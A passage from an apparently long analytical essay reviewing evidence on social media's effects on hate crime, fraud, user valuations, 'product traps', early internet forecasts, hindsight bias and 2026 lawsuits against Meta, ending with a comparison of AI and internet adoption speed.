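A later study makes it less likely that hateful posts affected only the timing of attacks. In 2017 Germany passed a law, the NetzDG, that threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to delete illegal posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that the law reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. If posts had changed only when attacks happened, a permanent reduction in hateful posts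 should not have lowered the total number of attacks. Two of the three researchers also wrote the earlier study, so it would help if another team confirmed the result.

### VK and hate crime in Russia

Bursztyn and colleagues studied longer-term effects, using the same accident of VK's history as the Russian protest study. They compared the spread of VK with hate crimes recorded from 2007 to 2015 by SOVA, a Russian non-governmental organisation. In the cities where a nationalist party had done best in 2003, before VK existed, 10% more VK users led to 21.7% more hate crimes, but VK had no effect in the cities where the party had done worst.

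An average across all cities would have hidden this difference. The effect was also stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people who already hated minorities find each other.

VK seems to have changed opinions too. People may not admit to prejudice, so the researchers used a list experiment with more than 4,000 people. Each person saw a list of statements and said only how many they agreed with. A randomly chosen group also saw an extra statement about disliking certain ethnic groups. If the average is 2.0 without that statement and 2.3 with it, about 30% of people agree with it, though no individual has revealed their answer. By this measure, a 10% increase in VK users raised the share of people with hostile views by 9.5%. When the researchers asked directly, they found no significant effect, perhaps because people had become more careful about what they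 admitted.

These estimates depend on the link between students at Durov's university and later VK use. The correction to the protest study showed that this link can weaken a lot when researchers adjust for geography differently. The contrast between nationalist and other cities is therefore more informative than the exact figure of 21.7%.

### How much do people lose to online fraud?

Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. That is about $50 per person across the whole population. But the losses were reported in about 860,000 complaints, an average of around $19,000 each, and some people lost their life savings.

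The total is too low as a measure of online fraud, because many victims are too embarrassed to complain or don't expect to get their money back. But it could be too high as a measure of the harm the internet has done, because criminals sold fake investments by telephone and sent companies false invoices by post long before they used email. If someone who lost $19,000 online would otherwise have lost $10,000 to a telephone swindler, the internet added only $9,000 to the loss.

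To measure the net effect, researchers would need consistent figures for all kinds of fraud from before and after the internet spread, which a count of online complaints can't provide. Much of the loss probably wouldn't have happened without the internet, because a criminal can now contact millions of people in other countries at almost no cost, but $16.6 billion is not an estimate of that additional loss.

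### Who benefits a great deal?

Social media could matter most to people who have nobody nearby to turn to, such as a gay teenager in a hostile town or someone with a rare illness. The evidence is mostly testimony. In a Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 52% of American teenagers said that what they saw on social media made them feel more accepted, or feel that they had people who would support them through tough times. In Thorn's *Online Grooming* (2022), a survey of 1,200 people aged 9 to 17, one in three said their closest friendships had formed online. Facebook's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) similarly cited a survey in which 81% of teenagers said social media helped them connect.

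These answers deserve the same caution as surveys of harm. Teenagers can say that a friend helped them, but not whether they would have found another friend without the app. The surveys also cover teenagers in general, so they don't show whether isolated teenagers benefit most. The closest causal evidence, the 2018 Facebook trial, suggests the opposite, because people with less of a social life offline gained more from leaving. But those were adults, and a group average could again hide a few people whom Facebook helped a great deal.

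Haidt and Rausch argue that benefits are irrelevant to whether a product is safe, since many teenagers would also report benefits from alcohol. That is reasonable if the question is only whether social media harm a substantial number of people. But a decision about an age limit has to consider benefits too, because a limit could cut off teenagers who depend on online support.

For online medical information, too, grateful patients are easier to find than causal estimates. A parent who reads about a child's unusual symptoms may find the right specialist years earlier, or may find a useless cure. Johnson and Persico found gains in physical health, but they attribute them mainly to better local economies, so we can learn little from those gains about the effects of medical information.

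The best causal evidence of a large benefit to a small group comes from money transfers. M-Pesa lets people in Kenya send money by phone, using local agents who take in and pay out cash. In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared areas where agents became common at different times, and estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of the country's total, out of extreme poverty. Like other rollout studies, this one could be biased if agents set up first in places that were already improving. M-Pesa worked by text message on basic phones, so the result shows the value of mobile networks more than of the internet.

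Emergency warnings could have the largest benefit per person, since a message that arrives ten minutes before a flood can save a whole family. Agencies know how many alerts they send, but they can't count the people who would have died without them. Even survivors who got a message in time can't tell whether a neighbour would have warned them a minute later. Sirens, radio and television often carry the same warning, so the internet helps only the people they don't reach in time, and any harm from false rumours must be subtracted from that benefit.

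## What are these services worth to the people who use them?

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far using questionnaires, crime records or economic statistics. Economists can also estimate what a service is worth to its users. If someone would pay up to $20 for a book and buys it for $12, the $8 difference is their consumer surplus. *How much is social media worth?* cites an estimate that eBay users gained a median surplus of $4 per transaction in 2003, and $7 billion in total.

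People don't pay to search the web or use Facebook, so economists can't infer the value of these services from purchases. They rely instead on willingness to accept, the payment people would want for giving up a service.

### How to put a price on something free

Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, asked people to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a stated payment, and offered different people different payments. If 30% would give up Facebook for a month for $10, 50% for $45 and 70% for $150, the median value of a month of Facebook is $45.

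People may exaggerate or not think very hard when nothing depends on their survey answers. Answers are more reliable when some participants really have to give up the service, as some did with Facebook in this study. In the 2018 Facebook trial, which also used real stakes, each person named the lowest payment they would accept to quit, and a computer then made an offer that did not depend on their answer. Anyone whose figure was below the offer could quit and receive the full offer.

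This gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose a month of Facebook is worth $50 to someone. If they ask for $80 and the offer is $60, they miss a deal that would have left them $10 better off. If they ask for $30 and the offer is $40, they give up something worth $50 for $40.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had only survey answers on the value of whole categories of service. MIT Sloan reported the three highest values, and the news site Pulse Kenya listed all eight.

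| Service | Median payment wanted to give it up for a year |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Online video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

According to Geography Realm's *How Much Would You Need to be Paid*, the researchers' explanation is that search, email and maps have few substitutes. Someone who loses a messaging app, by contrast, can still phone or email.

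The ranking is more believable than the amounts. An economist's blog post, Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), called the figure for search hard to believe. Together the eight services come to over $32,000 a year, roughly a typical American's income at the time. The figures are also somewhat inconsistent. The same research valued Facebook alone at $40 to $50 a month, or about $500 a year, but all social media at only $322 a year. The samples and questions differed, but people should value all social networks together more than Facebook alone.

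Search alone would be worth more than four times Syverson's highest estimate for the whole internet. But that value could explain little of the productivity slowdown, because search and email were already common by 2004.

### From one user to a national total

A national total is the average value per user multiplied by the number of users. For example, the 2018 trial's average of $180 for four weeks of Facebook, multiplied by 172 million American users, gives its total of $31 billion. Multiplying that by the 13 four-week periods in a year gives about $400 billion, or 2% of American GDP in 2018. This assumes that a year without Facebook is 13 times as bad as four weeks without it.

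Using the trial's median of $100 instead would give $224 billion a year, and using $45 a month would give $93 billion. The mean is the right figure for a total because it includes the people who value Facebook most, but a few very high answers can raise it a lot. For example, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, found that American users wanted a mean of $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, but a median of $11.40. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year using the mean and $16 billion using the median.

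### Why do people want so much to stop and offer so little to start?

*Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, a chapter by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) in the volume edited by Helliwell and colleagues, describes a national survey that asked some people how much they would pay to use a platform and others how much they would need to be paid to stop. Among Facebook users, the median answers were $5 a month to use it and $99 to give it up. In an earlier pilot survey, 46% of users said they would pay nothing.

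In theory the two amounts should be about the same. In practice, people often want about twice as much to give up something they own, such as a coffee mug, as they would pay to get it, because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. But a ratio of 20 to 1 is far larger than usual, and Sunstein suggests several reasons for it:

- Some people may be protesting against the idea of paying for something that has always been free.
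- A question about paying reminds people of what else they could buy, but a question about accepting money may not.
- Some people may think that they are wasting their time on social media, even though they keep using it.

The choice of question therefore matters as much as the choice between mean and median. The average Facebook user in Sunstein's survey would pay $17.58 a month. For 172 million users, that comes to $36 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $400 billion above.

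People don't seem to have answered either question very carefully. The median payment they wanted was between $88 and $100 for each of the nine platforms in the survey, and it was lower for YouTube than for Pinterest. Many people probably just picked a round number. Still, Sunstein's figure of $99 for Facebook is very close to the $100 median in the 2018 trial, where the stakes were real, so the lack of real stakes in the survey may not have inflated it much.

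People also asked for up to 14% less money to stay off Facebook once they had spent a month without it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual method overstates the benefits of social media, though they still think these are enormous. Sunstein finds it odd that the fall was so small, because people had just had a slightly happier month and, by his estimate, still wanted about $86 to repeat it. They may have stuck close to their first answer, or failed to notice a small improvement. They may also care about things besides their mood, such as following the news and keeping in touch with relatives. If so, the payment they want includes benefits that a happiness questionnaire doesn't measure.

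### An experiment on quitting together

All these questions assume that everyone else keeps using the service. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked how the answers would change if other people left too, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Students answered three questions about a four-week break. For each question, they chose between quitting and staying at a series of different payments.

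The students first said how much money they would want to quit alone. They then said how much they would want if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to quit for money. Finally, they chose between everyone quitting, including themselves, and everyone staying.

In the last question, a student who preferred everyone to quit had to choose again, between everyone quitting and everyone staying while the student received, say, $40. A student who still chose quitting turned down the $40, and so was in effect paying $40 for everyone to quit. The researchers said they would pay the other students just enough to make up for quitting, so the student choosing had less reason to worry about them.

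| Four-week break | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users quitting alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Users quitting when others have been asked to quit | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Users, if everyone quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Non-users, if everyone else quits | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

These are averages. The 2023 draft of the paper gave $59 and $47 for quitting alone, and $28 and $10 for quitting together. Sunstein quotes those figures.

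About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave the platform. The result is much clearer for TikTok. Instagram users would pay $6 on average, but that could easily be due to chance, because it comes from 235 people whose answers differ by hundreds of dollars. The median Instagram user would want to be paid $10 to lose the platform.

### How a product trap works

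People caught in a product trap use a product but would prefer that nobody did. Sunstein compares them to someone invited to a party, who might go because their friends will be there and staying away would look rude, but would be delighted if the host cancelled.

The TikTok averages show how this can happen. A typical user would pay $24 for a campus without TikTok, so if that campus is valued at zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Quitting alone would be another $55 worse, or −$79. Each student is therefore better off staying on TikTok while the others use it, though they would all prefer a campus without it.

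Ordinary consumer surplus = −24 − (−79) = $55

Value of TikTok existing = −24 − 0 = −$24

The ordinary measure compares using TikTok with being the only person left out, so part of what it counts as enjoyment is relief at not being left out. For 100 such students, it would show a benefit of $5,500, when TikTok's existence leaves them $2,400 worse off.

Students who don't use TikTok provide a rough check on the −$79, since they already live among people who do. They would pay $65 for those people to stop using it. We would expect a somewhat smaller figure from them, because the people who most mind being left out have probably joined.

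The researchers also asked the users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Another 33% of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, which could keep people on a platform even if none of their friends used it.

An agreement to quit together might not last. TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave even when the researchers had asked everyone else to leave. Each student would therefore be tempted to go back while the others stayed away, and if enough went back, the trap would return.

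### What the students' answers can't show

No campus quit, because the researchers had promised to go ahead only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never came close. They admit this may be near the boundary of deception. Students who answered the Instagram or maps version put the chance of it happening at about 45% on average, so many seem to have taken the question seriously. But they were still predicting how they would feel on a campus that had quit, which none of them had experienced.

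The sample was also unusual. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part in a deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. Most participants were women, and their average age was 21, so the results may not apply to parents, pensioners or 13-year-olds.

Wanting a month's break from a platform is also different from wanting it abolished. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to take a month off, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted only a temporary break that everyone took together. Fewer Instagram users would pay for such a break (46%) than would prefer a world without Instagram (57%). The experiment is good evidence that product traps exist and that ordinary estimates of consumer surplus can be badly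 wrong, but it can't provide a reliable national figure for the loss.

### Which services do people wish did not exist?

The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone use. Students valued the apps less when everyone would lose them, but the value stayed well above zero. In a 2026 brief, Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 5% would prefer a world without map apps.

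A 2024 Harris Poll of young Americans, which Jonathan Haidt and a co-author described in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024), found a similar contrast. Only 17% wished that nobody had invented the internet, while 19% said the same of messaging apps and 21% of the smartphone. The share was 34% for Instagram, 37% for Facebook and 43% for Snapchat. Fortune reported that the share was highest for TikTok and X, at around half, and 15% for YouTube.

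Messaging had the lowest value of the eight services above. People can replace it easily, so they don't want much money to give it up, but few feel worse off because it exists. The amount people want for giving up a service therefore doesn't show whether they are glad it exists or resent it.

In the same poll, however, 52% said social media had benefited their lives and 29% said it had hurt them, so regret is not the same as harm. The answers can also change quickly or depend on the wording. MediaPost's *Gen Z Is Always On TikTok, But They Don't Like It Anymore* reports a newer Harris Poll in which only 25% of Gen Z wished that TikTok had never existed.

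### Can the gains from search make up for the losses from social media?

For the average adult, the monetary value of search, email and maps is probably greater than the losses from TikTok and Instagram. Taken at face value, the estimates for search, email and maps add up to about $29,600 a year for a typical user. People want about 20 times as much money to give up Facebook as they would pay for it, and dividing the total by 20 still leaves about $1,500. The students' losses from TikTok and Instagram, at $24 and $6 for four weeks, add up to $390 a year.

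Email may need an even larger discount. Someone who gave it up alone could lose their job, but if everyone gave it up, offices would go back to phones and letters. Part of the $8,414 therefore reflects the disadvantage of being the only person without email, as with TikTok. This problem affects the value of maps less, because students still valued them when everyone would lose them.

The $390 also leaves out harm to children, effects on politics and any damage that users don't notice, because it comes from adults judging their own interests. The gains and losses go to different people, so helping a driver find the way home doesn't help a girl who gets depressed after joining Instagram.

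The surplus from search is a good reason to think that people are better off with the internet than without it. But a country could restrict TikTok and still have search engines, so the decision whether to restrict it depends on what TikTok itself is worth, including to the 40% of student users who would not pay to be rid of it.

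## Were these transitions moderate, or do they only look moderate in hindsight?

Today, anyone judging the internet knows how it turned out, and that knowledge may distort their judgement. Forecasts from the 1990s show what people expected beforehand.

### How good were the early forecasts?

In February 1995 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for about twenty years, published a *Newsweek* essay headlined "The Internet? Bah!" He wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" and that no computer network would change the way government works (excerpted in Elon University's archive of early predictions). He also mocked the idea that people would buy books over the internet. Amazon began selling them online within months, as The 1995 Blog's *'The Internet? Bah!'* (2015) points out.

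Stoll did have reasons for his doubts. He thought there was no trustworthy way to send money online, and Quartz agrees that fraud and mistrust were real obstacles for early online shops. Even in late 1999, only just over a third of American internet users bought things online. According to Quartz, Stoll's mistake was to assume the internet would stay as it was in 1995. He later wrote that few of his mistakes "have been as public as my 1995 howler".

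The economist Paul Krugman made an equally famous forecast in a magazine column, *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998). He argued that people expect too much of technology. His example was a 1967 book by the futurist Herman Kahn, who correctly predicted home computers and pocket phones but also expected a 30-hour working week by 2000. By Krugman's count, only about a third of the 100 innovations Kahn thought very likely had arrived. Krugman then predicted that productivity would drop sharply in 1998 and that the internet's growth would slow drastically, because "most people have nothing to say to each other". By about 2005, he wrote, it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

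Productivity growth stayed high until 2004, and Krugman later admitted he had been wrong to doubt the boom, according to Econlib (2014), an economics website. He was also wrong about the internet's growth. His comparison of the internet with the fax machine is harder to judge, and BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* partly defends it. If the internet added about 0.25 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the late 1990s, its measured effect was modest, and growth slowed at about the time Krugman had named. But nobody has a similar figure for the fax machine, and the internet, unlike the fax machine, took away almost half of American newspapers' advertising revenue.

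Krugman was arguing against people who believed a great technology-led boom had begun. They were right for about six more years, but many expected the boom to last much longer.

Others promised that the web would spread democracy. In a 1995 book, Stoll mocked the hope that citizens would get quick replies from officials and that politicians would rely less on expensive television advertising, according to Elon University. *Digital Life 2020* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2020) reports that 72% of technology experts surveyed in 2010 expected the internet to make governments, businesses and other institutions significantly more efficient and responsive by 2020. One of the experts, Stephen Downes, said in 2020 that the change had been surprisingly slow and would take another ten years. The evidence on democracy itself, described earlier, is mixed.

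### The warning about isolation

In February 2000, Nie and Erbring, researchers at a Stanford University institute, published *Internet and Society*, one of the first large surveys of how the internet was changing daily life. They surveyed 4,113 American adults, including people without internet access. Among those who used the internet for at least five hours a week, 26% said they talked less to friends and family on the phone, 13% said they spent less time with them, and 8% said they went to fewer social events.

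In Stanford University's *Study offers early look at how Internet is changing daily life* (2000), Norman Nie said the internet "could be the ultimate isolating technology". The press release reported that about a quarter of regular users spent less time with family and friends, "either in person or on the phone". Less time on the phone accounted for most of that quarter. Nie and Erbring noted that people might have switched to email, or the modem might have been tying up the family's only phone line. About two-thirds of internet users were online for less than five hours a week, and most of them reported no large changes in their lives.

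Other researchers objected at the time. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni told RFE/RL, a broadcaster, that people form strong relationships online, including many they could not find any other way. A survey by the University of California, Los Angeles found that Americans used the internet extensively without sacrificing their social lives, according to NSF's *New Report Challenges Assumptions About What the Internet Means to the Public*.

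An earlier study, *Internet Paradox* (Kraut et al., 1998), had seemed to support Nie's warning. It followed 169 people during their first year or two online and found that those who used the internet more became lonelier and more depressed. But *Internet Paradox Revisited*, a three-year follow-up, found that these effects had faded. In a newer sample of 406 people who had just bought a computer or television, internet use generally went with better well-being, though introverts and people with little support did worse.

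The table scores these forecasts on direction, size and timing.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoll: online shopping and news will not catch on | Wrong | Far too low | Looked right for a few years |
| Krugman: productivity will fall | Wrong for 1998 | Wrong for 1998 | Growth slowed, but six years later |
| Krugman: no more important than the fax | Not applicable | Too low, though less so for productivity | Internet use kept growing long after 2005 |
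| A lasting "new economy" | Right at first | Too high after 2004 | The boom ended too soon |
| More democracy | Mixed | No agreed measure | Slower than experts expected |
| Stanford: more isolation | Wrong for most early users, perhaps right for later teenagers | No figure for the total effect | Too early, if right at all |

The entry for teenagers reflects the later fall in the time they spent with friends in person, which has several possible causes. Nie was right that "everybody is going to be a user soon."

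### Why do people remember the worst forecasts?

These forecasts are not a random sample. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (The 1995 Blog, 2018) describes how people keep rediscovering Stoll's essay because it was so wrong. His better observations get less attention, such as his complaint that online "every voice is heard" and that "when most everyone shouts, few listen". His defenders consider this a fair description of social media.

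Krugman's line about the fax machine became a meme that people often use to discredit his other opinions, according to the fact-checking site Snopes. In the same column, he predicted that raw material prices would surge within 20 years. That forecast came true (Econlib, 2010) but is much less famous.

A fairer test would start from a wider collection of predictions. Elon University has gathered more than 4,000 about the internet, made by about a thousand people between 1990 and 1995. The researchers began with 200 well-known names, so the collection leaves out most ordinary opinion. They did not score the predictions because they thought it was too soon.

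The expert surveys were also less one-sided than the famous quotations. In 2007–08, 56% of the experts disagreed that the internet would greatly increase social tolerance by 2020. Lee Rainie, who worked on the surveys, thinks most of the forecasts were strikingly accurate. But Rainie and colleagues report that 81% of those asked in 2009–10 expected the internet to make people more intelligent by 2020, an effect nobody has clearly shown. So we can't judge from the famous failures whether forecasters generally expected too much or too little.

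### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past outcome as more predictable than it was before it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment, in which students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group, not told the result, estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading an extra sentence that gave one of these outcomes as the true one.

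The students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average. Those who read that the British had won put the chance at 57%. The effect also appeared when the reported result was false. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result.

Fischhoff repeated the test with three other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. In a second experiment, students who knew the outcome tried to answer as if they did not, but still overestimated how well they would have predicted it.

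People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the chances of 15 possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months tended to remember giving higher estimates than they had.

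Hindsight bias is probably real, but its strength varies. Attempts to repeat the 1975 findings had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. People can also partly correct the bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it an average chance of 59%, but lowered this to 49% when asked to judge as if they did not know it. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories shifted towards the outcome even though the outcome came to seem less inevitable.

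Hindsight bias can change how risky the whole transition seems to have been, though it can't change a trial's estimate that leaving Facebook improves mood by 0.06 SD. Suppose that in 1995 someone gave rich countries a 60% chance of adopting the internet without a disaster, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If knowing the outcome doubles those odds to 3 to 1, the same person will now think the chance was 75%. The risk of disaster will seem to have been 25% rather than 40%, although they have learned nothing new about the dangers of 1995.

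### What else can make the effects look smaller?

The families in the Kraut study may have adapted by learning to use the internet in ways that did them less harm, or more of their friends may have come online. Either would be a real improvement. But people can also get used to a loss without making up for it. A voter who has never read a detailed report of a council meeting is unlikely to notice that the local paper no longer prints one.

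Adaptation can also make a technology look more valuable than it was when it arrived. Someone who has thrown away their paper maps will want more money to give up a map app than the app was worth to them at first. The writer Nicholas Carr, one of the experts Rainie and colleagues interviewed, uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "technological momentum" for what happens when a society has organised itself around a technology and can no longer easily change course.

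Comparison groups have also disappeared. In December 1999, 45% of American adults had no internet access, so researchers could compare them with similar people who had it. By 2026 only 3% did not use the internet, and they probably differ from everyone else in many ways. Nie and Erbring had a good comparison group in their sample, but they based their warning about isolation on internet users' reports of how their own lives had changed.

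Some harms take a long time to appear. Newspapers cut their staff years before many of them closed, and students with longer access to Facebook had worse mental health. Someone who joined Instagram in 2012 at age 12 is now about 26, so it is too early to know how it will affect them in middle age.

Survivors also write the history. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians drag "into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and push the losers into the background. A closed newspaper can't report on what its town lost, and a survey about whether Facebook improved people's lives can't include those who died in Myanmar.

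### What can make the effects look larger?

People have worried about new media many times before. *They Built What?!* (Magid, 2024), an article for the online safety group ConnectSafely, gives examples going back to Socrates, who feared that writing would weaken memory. A 1941 study of several hundred children concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. People worried about the telephone too, but the sociologist Claude Fischer studied three Californian communities and found that it had strengthened social ties.

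Magid also summarises Amy Orben's explanation of why these panics recur, which she calls a "Sisyphean cycle". People worry about a new technology. Politicians then take up the worry, sometimes for their own gain, and ask scientists for a solution. The scientists have no good theory to build on, so they start again with the questions their predecessors asked about radio or television. Before they have useful answers, another technology becomes popular and the cycle restarts.

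This history is a good reason not to treat public alarm as evidence of harm, but it doesn't show that the alarm is wrong this time. We also know little about what radio or comic books did to children, so the common belief that those fears were baseless may partly reflect hindsight.

Magid made both kinds of mistake. His 1994 guide to child safety online focused on risks that turned out to be rare, and his early work did not mention cyberbullying, mental health or obsessive use.

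Vivid cases can make a danger seem more common than it is. Magid describes a popular American television programme about online predators, which ran from 2004 to 2007 and helped start a panic. He also recalls people claiming that as many as 85% of young people had suffered cyberbullying, when most estimates at the time were below 10%. But a rare danger can become common later. In Instagram's 2021 survey, about one in nine users aged 13 to 15 reported bullying in a single week.

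People can also blame technology for trends that have other causes. Americans' dislike of the opposing party was growing decades before Facebook, and the 2008 recession hurt both newspapers and young people looking for work. Such causes are easy to overlook because they are less visible than phones.

### From the optimism of 2011 to the courts

In 2011 protesters in Egypt and other Arab countries used Facebook and Twitter to organise, and many commentators saw social media as a force for democracy. That year, 51% of the experts surveyed said technology companies would protect their users from government interference by 2020. By then, according to Stowe Boyd, one of the experts, companies in many countries were openly helping repressive governments watch their citizens.

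In 2009–10 the futurist Jamais Cascio argued against Carr's fear that Google was making people stupid, but he later changed his mind. In 2020 he said that he and other futurists had seen the internet as a tool for thinking and failed to anticipate how well it would manipulate emotion. He added that if Carr had asked whether Facebook was making people stupid, it would be hard to answer no.

Official opinion hardened too. UN investigators criticised Facebook's role in Myanmar in 2018, the US Surgeon General issued warnings about social media in 2023 and 2024, and Australia's age limit took effect in December 2025. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury held Meta liable for endangering children and misleading consumers about its platforms' safety. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman known as KGM. The jury found that the companies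 had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", according to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026).

The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in damages. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta and Google appealed (Talk 650 KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Meta disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

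Several other cases ended without a verdict:

- In July a Florida teenager dropped a lawsuit against Meta days before the trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*.
- In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, as reported in PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal ended a federal jury trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).
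- In October Meta settled with another teenager during a trial over claims that its platforms had caused her mental health problems, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

These results are weak evidence about the average effect of social media. The Los Angeles jury decided whether two companies were responsible for harming one person. A settlement doesn't establish what caused the harm, and its size depends partly on what a company fears it would lose in court, so even $17 billion, about $400 for every American aged 10 to 19, is not an estimate of the damage.

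### Did the evidence change, or only opinion?

Some of the evidence is new. Most of the trials, the college study and many of the broadband studies appeared after 2011. The Los Angeles and New Mexico juries also saw internal documents and heard from former employees. After Babel quotes a chat in which a Meta researcher called Instagram "a drug" and described the company's staff as "basically pushers". Messages like this can show what employees believed, which matters a great deal in court, but they don't measure how many users were harmed. Company research is more useful for that, especially Instagram's survey of unwanted sexual advances.

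But the best trials don't explain why opinion became so much harsher. The much larger 2020 experiment found a smaller benefit from leaving Facebook than the 2018 one. If public opinion had followed these estimates, it would have softened slightly when the larger study came out.

A favourable view of social media could have been reasonable in 2011 and still be wrong about the services teenagers use today. The decline in American teenagers' mental health dates from about 2012, so the optimists of 2011 could not have seen most of it. TikTok and the ranked feeds on Instagram and Twitter were also introduced after 2011.

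The subject also changed, from mostly protesters and dictators in 2011 to mostly children in 2026. A verdict about a girl who used Instagram and YouTube does not refute the claim that VK helped Russians to protest. Opinion therefore changed partly because of new evidence about what companies knew and about direct harms to children, partly because people were discussing a different subject, and probably partly because of the alarm that Orben describes.

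### Where does "moderate" fit?

As noted at the start, "moderate" can mean small compared with other causes, small as a share of a trend, small in monetary terms, or free of catastrophes. Whether these transitions were moderate depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Evidence | Was it moderate? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured productivity | About 0.25 points a year in the late 1990s | Yes |
| Value that GDP misses | A gain of up to nearly 5% of American GDP between 2004 and 2015 | Not if the highest estimate is right |
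| Adults' mood | 0.04 to 0.09 SD better after weeks off one platform | Yes, for one person leaving one platform |
| Young people's mental health | Rough calculations from a twentieth to a third of the decline | Unknown |
| American polarization | A small effect on individuals, with the national effect uncertain | Probably, compared with the whole 40-year rise |
| Local newspapers | Employment down 75% since 2005, mostly because of the internet | No |
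| Ethnic violence | Facebook helped to spread hatred before mass killings in Myanmar | No, even if its share of the blame was small |

Hindsight probably doesn't explain why the internet's contribution to productivity looks moderate, because economists calculated much of it at the time and it was already modest. It is less certain that the effects on mental health and polarization were moderate. Almost everyone in rich countries now lives among people who use social media, so researchers can no longer easily see what young people or politics would be like without it. If social media also harmed people who never used it, short trials would miss much of the damage, and both effects could turn out to be more than moderate.

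## What can the internet and social media tell us about AI?

People compare AI with the internet to support different conclusions. Some expect AI to change the economy slowly because the internet did, while others fear that AI companies will repeat the mistakes of social media companies. Most of these comparisons are about generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022.

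### Will AI spread as slowly as the internet did?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a slow transition. They call AI "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it and its largest effects will take decades. They don't mean that it will matter little, since they call even electricity and the internet normal.

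They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage can take longest. Factories, for example, had to reorganise to get the full benefit of electricity. A better AI model speeds up only the first stage, so its effects could come slowly even if models improve quickly.

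Early surveys suggest that AI is spreading faster than the internet did. By August 2024, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, and 28% of those with jobs had used it at work, according to Harvard University (2024). Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 56% of American adults said they used AI tools. The internet took about five years from the early commercial web to reach half of American adults, while AI took less than three. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, though it also finds that newer technologies generally spread faster than older ones.

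The internet is a big reason AI spread so quickly. Someone who wanted to go online in 1995 often had to buy a computer and pay for a slow connection. Most people who wanted to try ChatGPT in 2022 already had a computer and an internet connection.

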